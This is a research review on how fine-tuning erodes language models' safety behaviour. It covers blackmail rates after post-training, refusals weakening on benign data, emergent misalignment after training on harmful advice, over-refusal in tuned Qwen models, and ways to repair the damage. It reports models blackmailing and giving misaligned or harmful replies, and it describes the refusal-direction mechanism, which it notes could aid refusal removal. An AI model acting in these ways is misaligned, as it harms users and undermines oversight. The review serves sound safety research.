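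The blackmail rate of the model trained on the documents rose from zero to nearly a third, but forgetting doesn't explain all of that rise, because post-training also made the control more prone to blackmail. The change in the gap between the two models is a fairer measure of erosion. The gap shrank from 19 points to 5.5 after supervised fine-tuning, then was 12.5 after reinforcement learning. With 400 independent samples from each model, a gap of 5.5 points would arise by chance about one time in ten, while 12.5 is too large to attribute to chance. So some of the benefit survived, and supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the loss. The apparent recovery afterwards is small enough to be noise. The starting gap couldn't have been larger, because the model trained on the documents already showed no blackmail.

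Transferring the update afterwards restored almost all of the effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the transferred model also averaged 98 on three other measures of alignment, compared with 94 for the model given documents in mid-training and 93 for the control. However, its preferences were less consistent, with a decisiveness of 54, compared with 57 and 62 respectively for the other two models.

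The transferred model shows a laboratory what the documents can do before post-training weakens their effect. Because the model wasn't trained further after the addition, the experiment didn't test whether transfer makes the values more durable. It also had no direct-tuning arm, so the same documents might have suppressed blackmail just as well if the team had trained the finished model on them directly, possibly with more damage elsewhere.

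### Which order loses less

Alignment training and instruction tuning can each damage the results of the other when run second, because each stage changes the weights to fit its own data. The model keeps what it learned earlier only to the extent that the new data support it or leave it undisturbed. Benchmarks readily show a drop in reasoning after late safety training, but eroded values are harder to detect because the model may still endorse them in conversation. Detecting them requires tests in which the model has to give something up to act on those values.

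A laboratory can do alignment training both before and after instruction tuning. Kutasov and colleagues combine constitutional documents with later conversations and reinforcement learning, and report that the benefits add up. Training at both stages is a sensible default when the later data teach the same values, but this result doesn't show at which stage another million tokens of alignment data would help most.

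To settle that, a team would need one base model, one set of value documents and one full post-training recipe. It would add the documents before post-training in one arm and after it in another, transfer the update in a third, and use ordinary text in a control. Late alignment training usually uses conversations, so the team should repeat the comparison with the same values in that format. It would adjust the amount of data in each arm until the finished models acted on the values equally often in unfamiliar situations, then compare their reasoning, instruction-following, over-refusal and preferences.

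The choice of value matters too, because ordinary safety training could hide the erosion of a value it also teaches. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) uses compassion for animals, partly because it is separate from existing alignment work.

Nutter and colleagues came closest to this design with their four versions of Qwen3-14B, but their post-training was short and the models differed in how strongly they expressed the value. Cho and colleagues used longer post-training but did not test introducing the documents late in training.

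Every arm of the comparison should also have the same further training before the final tests. A value taught last has an unfair advantage because no later training has had a chance to erode it, and a laboratory or its customers may well fine-tune the model again. A team could run a smaller version of this test with the Nemotron models by giving the transferred model another round of the supervised fine-tuning that weakened the original documents' effect. If blackmail returned to around 30%, the transferred update would have worked mainly because it came last. If blackmail stayed near zero and the model kept its other abilities, adding values late would look considerably safer.

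## Whether refusals and safe behaviour survive ordinary fine-tuning

Safety training may weaken a model's reasoning, and a developer who downloads the finished model and teaches it something new may weaken its refusals. Researchers have seen refusals weaken even after training on data as harmless as school mathematics. The help-desk firm would have little reason to expect this, because its question-and-answer pairs contain nothing dangerous and no instructions to stop refusing.

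### The first measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two general instruction datasets. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of replies with the worst score.

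| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Llama gave about 53 fully harmful replies after fine-tuning on Alpaca, up from one before. The starting figures differ slightly between datasets because the team used each dataset's own system prompt before and after training.

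These Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. The team also tried a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 64, and found that higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass, with eight times as many at a batch size of 16 as at 128. Extra passes did not always make the models more harmful, probably because overfitted models gave worse answers to harmful requests too.

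Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects, in both models and on every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, but they could not inspect the data from that training.

### What later studies found

One objection to the early results is that the "harmless" datasets may not be entirely harmless. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that content moderation flagged examples in some datasets from earlier studies, and describe the damage from ordinary benign data in their own tests as comparatively modest.

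Training on mathematics problems also weakens refusals, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, though smaller ones than after training on harmful data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3-8B before and after training on 7,473 GSM8K problems. The version whose safety training had used one fixed refusal went from declining 60.6% of harmful requests to 16.2%, while the version whose safety training had used differently written replies went from 67.7% to 34.2%. The fixed-refusal version kept about a quarter of its refusals and the other about half, so the way a model learned to refuse affects how well its refusals last.

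Damage can also build up when a developer tunes the same model several times. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score dropped by 47.8 points after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a series of subjects.

These are laboratory experiments, and results may differ for the models people share. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested publicly shared fine-tunes of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks. The table shows how many points the fine-tunes' scores changed from the instruct model, before applying the safety patch the paper proposes. A negative number always means a worse result.

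| | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Llama fine-tunes, average | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |
| Four Qwen fine-tunes, average | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama fine-tunes, but they count the base model as one of them. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from a single model. On average, the shared models lost more knowledge than safety. All four Qwen models, by contrast, refused many more harmless requests than the original did. A fine-tune for function calling became 18.5 points better at resisting harmful requests but 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless ones.

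The sample was not random, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made less safe. One of these, a small Llama model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, lost only 1.9 points, so the safety score may not be very sensitive for a model this small. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning can cause a severe loss of refusals but usually does not.

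Some of the variation between studies comes from how they measure refusals and safety. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that searching replies for stock refusal phrases misses refusals in fine-tuned models, because tuning changes how a model words them. A reply can also be safe without being a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automated judges, one for compliance and one for harm, on models trained on Alpaca. The models complied more often than they gave harmful replies, and for the smallest Llama model the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

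Compliance rates can also understate the harm from fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini that, after training on Dolly, produced a death threat and sexual insults in some of its replies, which the original model had not done. A low compliance rate would not have revealed this, so a developer needs to read some of the replies as well as count refusals.

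### The gap between old answers and new ones

Wang and colleagues offer a reason why some harmless datasets do serious damage and others almost none. The target replies in a dataset may be close to or far from the answers the instruct model would already tend to give, and training has to close that gap. Across three instruct models and three safety benchmarks, harmless data with a large gap substantially weakened refusals of dangerous requests.

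Refusal behaviour degraded when the gap was large and the model closed it by changing its behaviour more generally. If the model could fit the new replies by learning a narrow exception, its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed, so the size of the gap did not predict the damage by itself. The experiment that separated these two conditions tested each combination in only one run, so only the large differences it found are reliable.

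This resembles the result for on-policy data, where instruct models forgot little when they learned from their own recent replies. It also gives the help-desk firm a way to check its data before training. The firm can have the instruct model answer a few hundred of the training questions and compare those answers with the target replies. It wants to teach the differences in product facts. If the target replies also have a very different manner, or show different judgement about what to answer, the firm should test refusals with particular care. A content filter would miss this problem because each example is harmless on its own.

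### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that refusals depend on the first few words of a reply. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after an apology and complying after an agreeable opening. If safety training mainly changed those first words, a small shift in them during fine-tuning could turn a refusal into compliance.

Fine-tuning tends to make its largest corrections at the start of the reply. When a model gives the target token a probability p, the derivative of the loss −log p with respect to the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is −(1 − p). Its size is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and 0.1 at p = 0.9. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to open ordinary replies with a few stock phrases of agreement, so training data without those phrases caused large gradients at the start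 of the reply. After ten updates, harmful compliance had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% when the model was trained on database queries, and to 22.1% when it was trained on summaries of conversations.

This fits how quickly refusals are lost and explains why the subject of the data matters so little. It explains less well why Qi and colleagues found larger losses for malware and fraud, since refusals on every subject tend to begin in similar ways. Refusals on those two subjects may have been weaker before fine-tuning.

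A related account distinguishes recognising a harmful request from refusing it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models and chat models share an internal signal that is strong for harmful prompts and weak for harmless ones. Post-training seems to connect this signal to refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism of this kind near the model's output, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to recover. Han and Takahashi's measurements are compatible with this account. In one Qwen coding model, the signal was almost the same as in the original model, but the coding model scored 13.5 points lower on harmful requests. Across all their models, changes in the signal were only weakly related to overall damage.

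Fine-tuning may also pull a model back towards its pre-training behaviour, as Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded from a model's loss of skills. If so, a model should lose most where its instruct and base versions differ most. The shared Llama models don't fit this. Their base version was 34.5 points worse than the instruct model at resisting cyber misuse, the largest gap in the table, but the seven fine-tunes lost only 0.6 points on average and four improved. This is a rough test because the fine-tunes had different purposes, including cyber security.

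*Safety Pretraining* (2025) provides better support for the idea that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pre-training habits. It compares models that learned about safety during pre-training with models that learned about it only from instruction tuning. All of them resisted harmful requests well at first. After training on GSM8K, the models with early safety training became only marginally less safe, while the others became less safe by a larger margin. This fits the idea because a return to pre-training habits would do little harm if those habits were already safe. But the early training might also have made refusals more robust in some other way.

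The third explanation is that training changes the model's persona, meaning the kind of author or assistant it writes as. A base model has learned to write in many voices, and post-training makes one of them the default. Fine-tuning on another author's replies could also make the model more likely to adopt that author's general character. The threats from GPT-4o-mini are consistent with this, since people wrote the Dolly replies and a model that imitates them might also pick up ruder habits. But there is little reason for worked solutions to mathematics problems to suggest a careless or hostile character. The persona explanation has stronger support when the training data are harmful.

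For a firm fine-tuning on harmless conversations, the opening-words explanation has the most direct evidence and fits the finding about gaps. All three mechanisms could operate in the same training run. To separate them, researchers could train two copies of an instruct model on the same facts, one with the model's usual openings and one with unfamiliar ones, and measure refusals and tone after every few updates.

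### What a base start changes

A base model has no trained refusals to lose, so the finished model's safety depends mostly on the safety data its developer adds. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe help in their final answers to a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows the results.

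| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% |
| Base, then reinforcement learning on instruction-following only | 10.3% |
| Base, then reinforcement learning on code only | 25.7% |
| Base, then reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 35.1% |
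| Base, then reinforcement learning on general tasks only | 55.7% |

Most of the safety on the Instruct branch appeared with supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, safety depended heavily on what the model was trained on instead. Training on mathematics left it almost as unsafe as the base model, and training on general tasks made it less safe. A base model may often fail to give usable help, so training that makes it more helpful can also make it more dangerous. Latif and colleagues warn that the checkpoints differ in both data and objectives, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either.

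Base models can refuse some harmful requests even without post-training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates between 15% and 48% for such models, which may partly come from assistant conversations in recent pre-training data. Developers can also make a base model safer during pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular reflections on safety to pre-training lowered the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version. Someone who downloads a typical base model can't assume that it will refuse harmful requests or that it was pre-trained for safety.

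Some developers release tuned base models without further safety work. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the example of two small DeepSeek-R1 models, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama base model and a Qwen mathematics model on about 800,000 replies from its large R1 model. The large model had undergone safety training, but nobody has documented any for the small ones. Their refusals must have come from pre-training or from examples among those replies. If a firm trains a base model on its own help-desk answers, those answers may contain no refusals, which would leave pre-training as the only source.

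An instruct model does not guarantee safety either. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). A developer who starts from such a model has few refusals to preserve and needs to add safety data whether they fine-tune the instruct model or its base model.

Refusals that a developer trains into a base model can also weaken during later fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that refusals added to a Llama 2 base model were easier to lose when the safety examples closely resembled the later training data. A developer who starts from a base model can choose safety examples that differ from that data, but someone who downloads an instruct model can't choose the examples it was trained on.

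No published study seems to have trained the base and instruct versions of one model on the same ordinary data and then compared how often each refuses dangerous requests. The closest is the *Chat Vector* experiment by Huang and colleagues. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then on about 80,000 conversations, most of them written by GPT-4. They then gave the models opening passages that invite abusive continuations, and an automated service scored what the models wrote from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

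After training on the Chinese text alone, the model that started from the base had a toxicity score of 0.16, and the one that started from the chat model had 0.11. After both were also trained on the same conversations, the scores were 0.09 and 0.08, so most of the chat model's advantage had disappeared. Update transfer gave 0.07 without using the conversations. But toxicity is a poor substitute for measuring refusals, because a model can give dangerous instructions in polite language.

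A team could compare the two starting points directly at little expense. It would train the base and instruct versions of one model on the same few thousand conversations, with and without the same set of safety examples, and measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in the four resulting models. Without the safety examples, the instruct version would probably do better. The useful result would be how many safety examples the base version needs to catch up.

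### Emergent misalignment from either start

Nutter and colleagues also asked whether the tendency to become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training comes from post-training. They trained LoRA adapters on both the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, using conversations with bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They then ran every adapter on the instruct model and asked each of eight harmless questions 100 times. Each condition had three training runs, giving about 2,400 replies per condition. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent.

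| | Medical advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tuning | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Update from the base model, normal strength | 0.13% | 0.0% |
| Update from the base model, scaled up | 15.8% (3 times) | 12.2% (2.5 times) |

At normal strength, the medical update learned on the base model produced about three misaligned replies, compared with about 360 from direct tuning. When scaled up, it produced as many as direct tuning, and the financial update produced somewhat fewer. The distribution of alignment scores and the rates on individual questions also resembled those from direct tuning.

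The base model had no post-training before it learned these updates, so they could not have distorted values or refusals taught by post-training. Whatever let the model generalise from bad advice on one subject to bad behaviour on others must already have been in its weights. Nutter and colleagues conclude that the tendency does not depend on post-training. On the persona account, the base model had already learned from pre-training how careless or malicious people write, and training on harmful advice made it more likely to write that way.

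The conclusion applies more clearly to learning the tendency than to showing it. All the answers came from an instruct model, so the experiment doesn't show how a tuned base model would behave without post-training. Tripling the update is also a large intervention. The replies stayed mostly coherent, so the model probably wasn't just broken, but a harmless update at the same strength would have been a useful control.

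The near-zero rates at normal strength are poor evidence that update transfer is safer, because transferred updates from conversational data tend to have weak effects in general. Nutter and colleagues attribute this weakness to a mismatch between the weights the update was trained on and the weights it was applied to, and training for three passes instead of one did not overcome it. A developer who scales up a transferred update should therefore repeat the safety tests.

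Other work also traces part of the tendency to pre-training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of pre-trained and instruct models on the test questions before any harmful training. Activations from either version could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. When Tice and colleagues trained their four models on three harmful datasets, all four became broadly misaligned, including those whose pre-training data included text about well-behaved AI systems. Early safety training can apparently preserve refusals when a model is fine-tuned on mathematics problems without preventing broad misalignment when it is fine-tuned on harmful advice.

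How often the effect occurs is less certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with more than 200 billion parameters, but Nutter and colleagues saw it in a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the disagreement may come from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual test's results depend on its few questions, its judge and its thresholds, and that the test can count lost ability as misalignment.

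The measured loss of safety can also depend on whether the test uses text or images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B on pictures of faces paired with racist replies. On a misalignment scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 41 on unrelated text questions and 71 on unrelated questions with images. With a much smaller adapter, it scored about 1 with text and 39 with images. If the help-desk firm's customers can send photographs, a text-only safety test could miss most of the damage.

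## What repair costs, and when the loss outweighs the gain

A developer whose model comes out of fine-tuning with weaker refusals or worse instruction-following can repair it, start again with a different approach, or accept the loss. How much work repair takes depends on whether training erased the old behaviour or only made it harder to elicit. If the behaviour is still in the weights, a short run of further training may bring it back, and sometimes a different prompt is enough. If it is gone, the developer has to train it in again, which may require data they don't have. Developers can't tell the two cases apart from an ordinary benchmark score. Harmon and colleagues point out that their own measure of forgetting also counts answers the model has retained but no longer gives.

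### Erased or only harder to call up

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's guess about which task a prompt calls for, and leaves its ability to do the old tasks in place. If T stands for the task, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ_T p(T | x) p(y | x, T).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model treats a multiple-choice question as a request for a letter 95% of the time, and then picks the right letter 90% of the time. It scores about 86%. After training on help-desk replies, it treats the same question as a customer's query 60% of the time and answers in prose. Its score drops to 36%, although it still picks the right letter 90% of the time when it answers with a letter. If this account is right, a different prompt should bring back the seemingly lost ability. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye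 and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues as evidence that it can.

In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) separated knowledge from instruction-following by testing the same items in two forms. The model either completes a plain sentence, such as one about the capital of Japan, or follows an instruction to pick the answer from a numbered list. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in turn, its accuracy on general tests fell 10.2 points in the instruction form and rose 1.9 points in the plain form.

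They then looked for the part of the model that carries an instruction. They focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and averaged each head's output over prompts containing worked examples. They then added together the averages for the ten heads with the largest effect on the answer. Adding this "instruction vector" to the original model raised its accuracy on a common-sense test from 24% to 68% on prompts without examples. Fine-tuning barely changed the vector, and adding it back to a tuned model restored the skill.

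Prompting alone did not restore the lost performance in Jiang and colleagues' model, which scored 14.7 points lower with worked examples in the prompt than without them. In Harmon and colleagues' coding and mathematics models, worked examples had restored most of the apparent losses. Jiang and colleagues tested only one model, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Retraining tests more directly whether knowledge has been lost. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. The researchers then tried to recover the old task by retraining, reasoning that if the model had lost the facts, its accuracy on the test questions would stay near zero. Accuracy recovered, so they concluded that the knowledge had survived.

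Palit and colleagues explain how so many facts can disappear at once and come back. They taught a small transformer made-up biographies in two groups, A and B, then trained it on new people whose details overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the new training data included no group A biographies, then declined slowly and did not recover again.

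In their simplified version of the model, each fact has a key

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i,

where μ is common to all facts, e_i is specific to one, and α sets how much they share. Training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact at a rate of approximately −αδ̄, where δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts. All the old facts therefore move together, towards the answers that are common in the new data. The differences between them survive, so the facts are hidden rather than lost. Once the model has learned the new facts, the normalisation step inside the network (which holds the size of its internal state constant) reverses the shift. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and these do the lasting damage. When the new answers were spread across both groups, the shared push largely cancelled out and only the slow damage remained.

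A sharp drop halfway through a run may therefore be temporary for the help-desk firm, whose answers all concern one product range. Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pre-trained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. They did not test whether this works for instruction-following or refusals, but if it does, the repair would take very little compute.

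In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which a symbol can be written in six equivalent ways, then continued training on sequences that used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three forms, but could still interpret those forms when they appeared earlier in a sequence. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

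The learning rate η affects the two losses differently. The number of steps before the output changes is proportional to 1/η, and the number before the internal representations erode is proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, a model takes ten times as many steps to change its behaviour but a hundred times as many to suffer lasting damage. This may partly explain why lower rates preserved so much skill in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments. The team saw a similar gap in a model pre-trained on two languages and then trained on one, but nobody has shown that the same proportions hold for a large instruct model.

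These experiments suggest that damage from a short fine-tuning run is often easy to undo, but becomes harder to undo as training continues. They mostly concern facts and output formats, so the findings may not apply to the consistency of a model's preferences.

### Replay and penalties

The simplest protection is to replay the old behaviour during fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes a case that resembles the help-desk firm's. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, and started from Qwen3-8B, which is already post-trained.

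| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat examples were replies that Qwen3-8B itself had written to requests from an open instruction dataset. Adding them prevented most of the damage, but the model learned 7 points less about the documents. If a developer keeps all the documents and adds chat in this proportion, training takes about 43% more computation, not counting the computation needed to generate the replies.

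No mixture kept the full IFEval score. Even training on chat data alone lowered it, and so did training the larger Qwen3-32B on its own replies. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts and its saved replies gradually stop matching what it would now produce. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding that replies sampled once from the starting model gave little protection. With LoRA, the model still forgot, and the adapter learned less about the documents.

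A penalty is an alternative to replay. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows as the model moves away from the original, either in its weights or in its outputs:

L = L_new + λ × (distance from the original model).

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the model's weights, most heavily for those that mattered most to earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalizes predictions that differ from the old model's, much as a KL penalty does. Jiang and colleagues compared both methods with LoRA without protection against forgetting on the six-task sequence.

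| Llama-2-7B-Chat | General tests, no examples | General tests, worked examples | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.8 | 54.3 | 18.7 |
| LoRA, no protection | 48.7 | 26.7 | 47.6 |
| EWC | 52.8 | 44.0 | 47.7 |
| LwF | 52.7 | 54.4 | 34.7 |
| LoRA guided by the instruction vector | 54.8 | 45.9 | 47.2 |

LwF prevented nearly all the damage but gave up 12.9 of the 28.9 points that unprotected training gained on the new tasks. EWC looks much better here, but on a different sequence of 15 tasks it did worse than no protection on both the general tests (45.8 against 50.3) and the new tasks (73.6 against 78.1). The last row is the team's own method, which adds the instruction vector at full strength at the start of training and then phases it out.

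Penalties on predictions require a frozen copy of the original model in memory and a pass through it for every batch. That pass takes about a third as much compute as the training. Finding λ is usually the larger burden, because too small a value protects nothing and too large a value stops the model from learning.

### Distillation from the original model

The last row of the Thinking Machines table shows the most effective published repair of this kind. In on-policy distillation, the damaged model writes replies to ordinary requests, and a teacher gives a probability to every token it wrote. Here the teacher is the original instruct model. Token y_t earns

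A_t = log p_teacher(y_t | …) − log p_student(y_t | …),

where both models see the same preceding text. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the token earns log 5, or about 1.6, and training makes it more likely. A token with 0.01 from the teacher and 0.4 from the student earns about −3.7. Since the student keeps writing new replies, its training data never go stale, and the teacher stays fixed.

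After this repair, the model's IFEval score was within 2 points of the released model's. The repair used no company documents, yet the score on questions about them rose from 36% to 41%, presumably because the model became better at using what it had already learned. The repair requires only general requests and the downloaded instruct model, so a firm can use it even when the publisher has withheld the base model. Thinking Machines reports results for instruction-following and knowledge, but not for refusals or preferences.

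The company doesn't report the cost of the repair run, but it can be estimated from the default settings. Each step uses 64 requests with four replies to each. If the run takes 100 steps and each reply is 500 tokens long, the model generates 12.8 million tokens. Generating a token, scoring it with an equally large teacher and training on it take about ten operations per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 10¹⁸ operations, or 2.3 hours on an A100 at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. Generating text uses processors less efficiently, so the real figure would be higher, but still small for a firm that can afford a fine-tuning run.

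How much a model loses depends partly on its teacher. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and averaged their scores on seven unrelated tests. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B base model, it lost 2.7 points on the unrelated tests and 1.9 in mathematics. When the teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, the student gained 6.2 points in mathematics and lost only 0.2 on the unrelated tests. With a teacher made by supervised fine-tuning of the same model, it lost 2.7 points on those tests. These results suggest that a developer should use the model's own earlier checkpoint as the teacher, even when a stronger model is available, but all the runs start from base models, so they don't test repair.

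Xu and colleagues also found that forgetting correlated more consistently with changes in the model's predictions on the unrelated tests than with changes in its predictions on the mathematics problems. A developer who wants early warning of forgetting should therefore measure KL divergence, or a similar measure, on ordinary user requests as well as on the new data.

Distillation can fail when the teacher changes during training. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the model acts as its own teacher, with extra information in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO avoided severe forgetting on IFEval and two other tests after training on a coding task. *Denser ≠ Better* applied SDPO to continual post-training and found that it caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes led to collapse. *Denser ≠ Better* also reports that the method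 works when the teacher's targets are stable. A frozen copy of the released instruct model meets that condition.

A falling distillation loss doesn't mean the repair has worked. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes two runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which reducing the loss did not by itself ensure better instruction-following. Neither run was repeated, but checking IFEval during the repair takes little compute and would reveal the problem.

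### Weight averaging and safety patches

Averaging needs no training at all. The developer mixes the weights of the original instruct model and the tuned one:

θ = (1 − α)θ_inst + αθ_tuned = θ_inst + α(θ_tuned − θ_inst).

Averaging a directly tuned model with its starting point is the same as scaling down its weight update. Lin and colleagues' study of the alignment tax found that averaging reduced the losses from RLHF. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting across the post-training methods they examined, but they leave open whether better merging techniques might.

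When Nutter and colleagues scaled down the direct update in their false-facts experiment, they recovered only a small part of the lost preference decisiveness. Averaging is very easy to try, since the developer only has to test a few values of α, but a developer should not choose a damaging training run expecting averaging to undo the damage.

A patch can also restore refusals without training. Han and Takahashi compare the instruct model's internal activations on contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and take the difference between the averages as a "safety direction". They turn this direction into an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, which a developer can attach to any fine-tune of the same instruct model and later remove.

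On the small Llama models, the patch raised resistance to harmful requests by an average of 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points lost. Over-refusal and general ability changed little. Across all four areas tested, the patch recovered an average of 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. Both averages include the untuned base model, so an ordinary fine-tuned model may gain less.

The patch worked less well on the Qwen models, whose main fault was refusing harmless requests. It recovered only about 36% of the overall loss, with sharper trade-offs between safety and usefulness. A developer should check whether refusals have increased or decreased before applying it. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands determined attackers, and they warn that publishing such directions could also help people who want to remove refusals.

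### The decision rule

Once a developer knows what a repaired model still lacks, the routes can be compared on one scale:

V = G − Σ_i w_i L_i − C.

G is the gain on the new task and L_i is the loss in ability i that remains after any repair, both in points. The weight w_i is how many points of gain the developer would give up to avoid losing one point of ability i. C is the cost of training and repair, converted into the same points. Leaving the released model alone has a value of zero, so a route is worth taking only if its value is positive and higher than that of every other route.

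L_i measures losses relative to the released instruct model. The choice of baseline matters most for rebuilding, because the rebuilt Qwen3-14B matched its own control but scored about 40 points below the released model on general abilities.

To supply facts, a developer can also put the relevant documents in the prompt without changing any weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model trained on new knowledge reached 89% accuracy, slightly less than a model given the right passage with each question. A help-desk firm with a good search system may therefore do at least as well without fine-tuning.

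The Thinking Machines figures show how much repair can change the decision. Leave C aside and count only instruction-following as a loss:

- Training on documents alone gains 25 points of knowledge and loses 40 on IFEval, so it is worthwhile only if w is below 25/40, or 0.63.
- With 30% chat data, the limit is 18/6, or 3.
- After distillation, it is 23/2, or 11.5.

A firm whose software depends on exact formats might set w at 2. It should reject the first model and accept the other two.

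Weights don't suit a loss that no gain can offset. For example, a company may reject any model that explains how to make a weapon, however much product knowledge the model has. It should then set limits, such as a maximum rate of harmful compliance and a maximum rate of over-refusal, discard every route that exceeds them, and apply the rule to the remaining routes.

### Two break-even calculations

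To compare two routes, a developer can calculate the weight at which they are equally good. If direct tuning gains more and also loses more, and the costs are similar, the break-even weight is

w* = (G_direct − G_transfer) / (L_direct − L_transfer).

Direct tuning wins below this weight and update transfer wins above it.

In the matched false-facts comparison, direct tuning produced 2.4 points more belief but lost 11.8 points more general ability. It is the better choice only for someone who values a point of general ability at less than about a fifth of a point of belief (2.4/11.8), and few developers would. Direct tuning also lost 27 points more preference decisiveness. If a point of decisiveness matters as much as a point of general ability, the threshold falls to 0.06 (2.4/38.8).

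The exact break-even ratio is unreliable because the 2.4-point difference arose mostly because Nutter and colleagues matched the two models imperfectly. If the true difference were 5 points, the ratio would be 0.42. With the fully trained direct model, which gained 11 points more belief and lost 14.5 points more ability, it is 0.76. Someone who needs the strongest possible belief therefore has a better case for direct tuning than the matched figures suggest.

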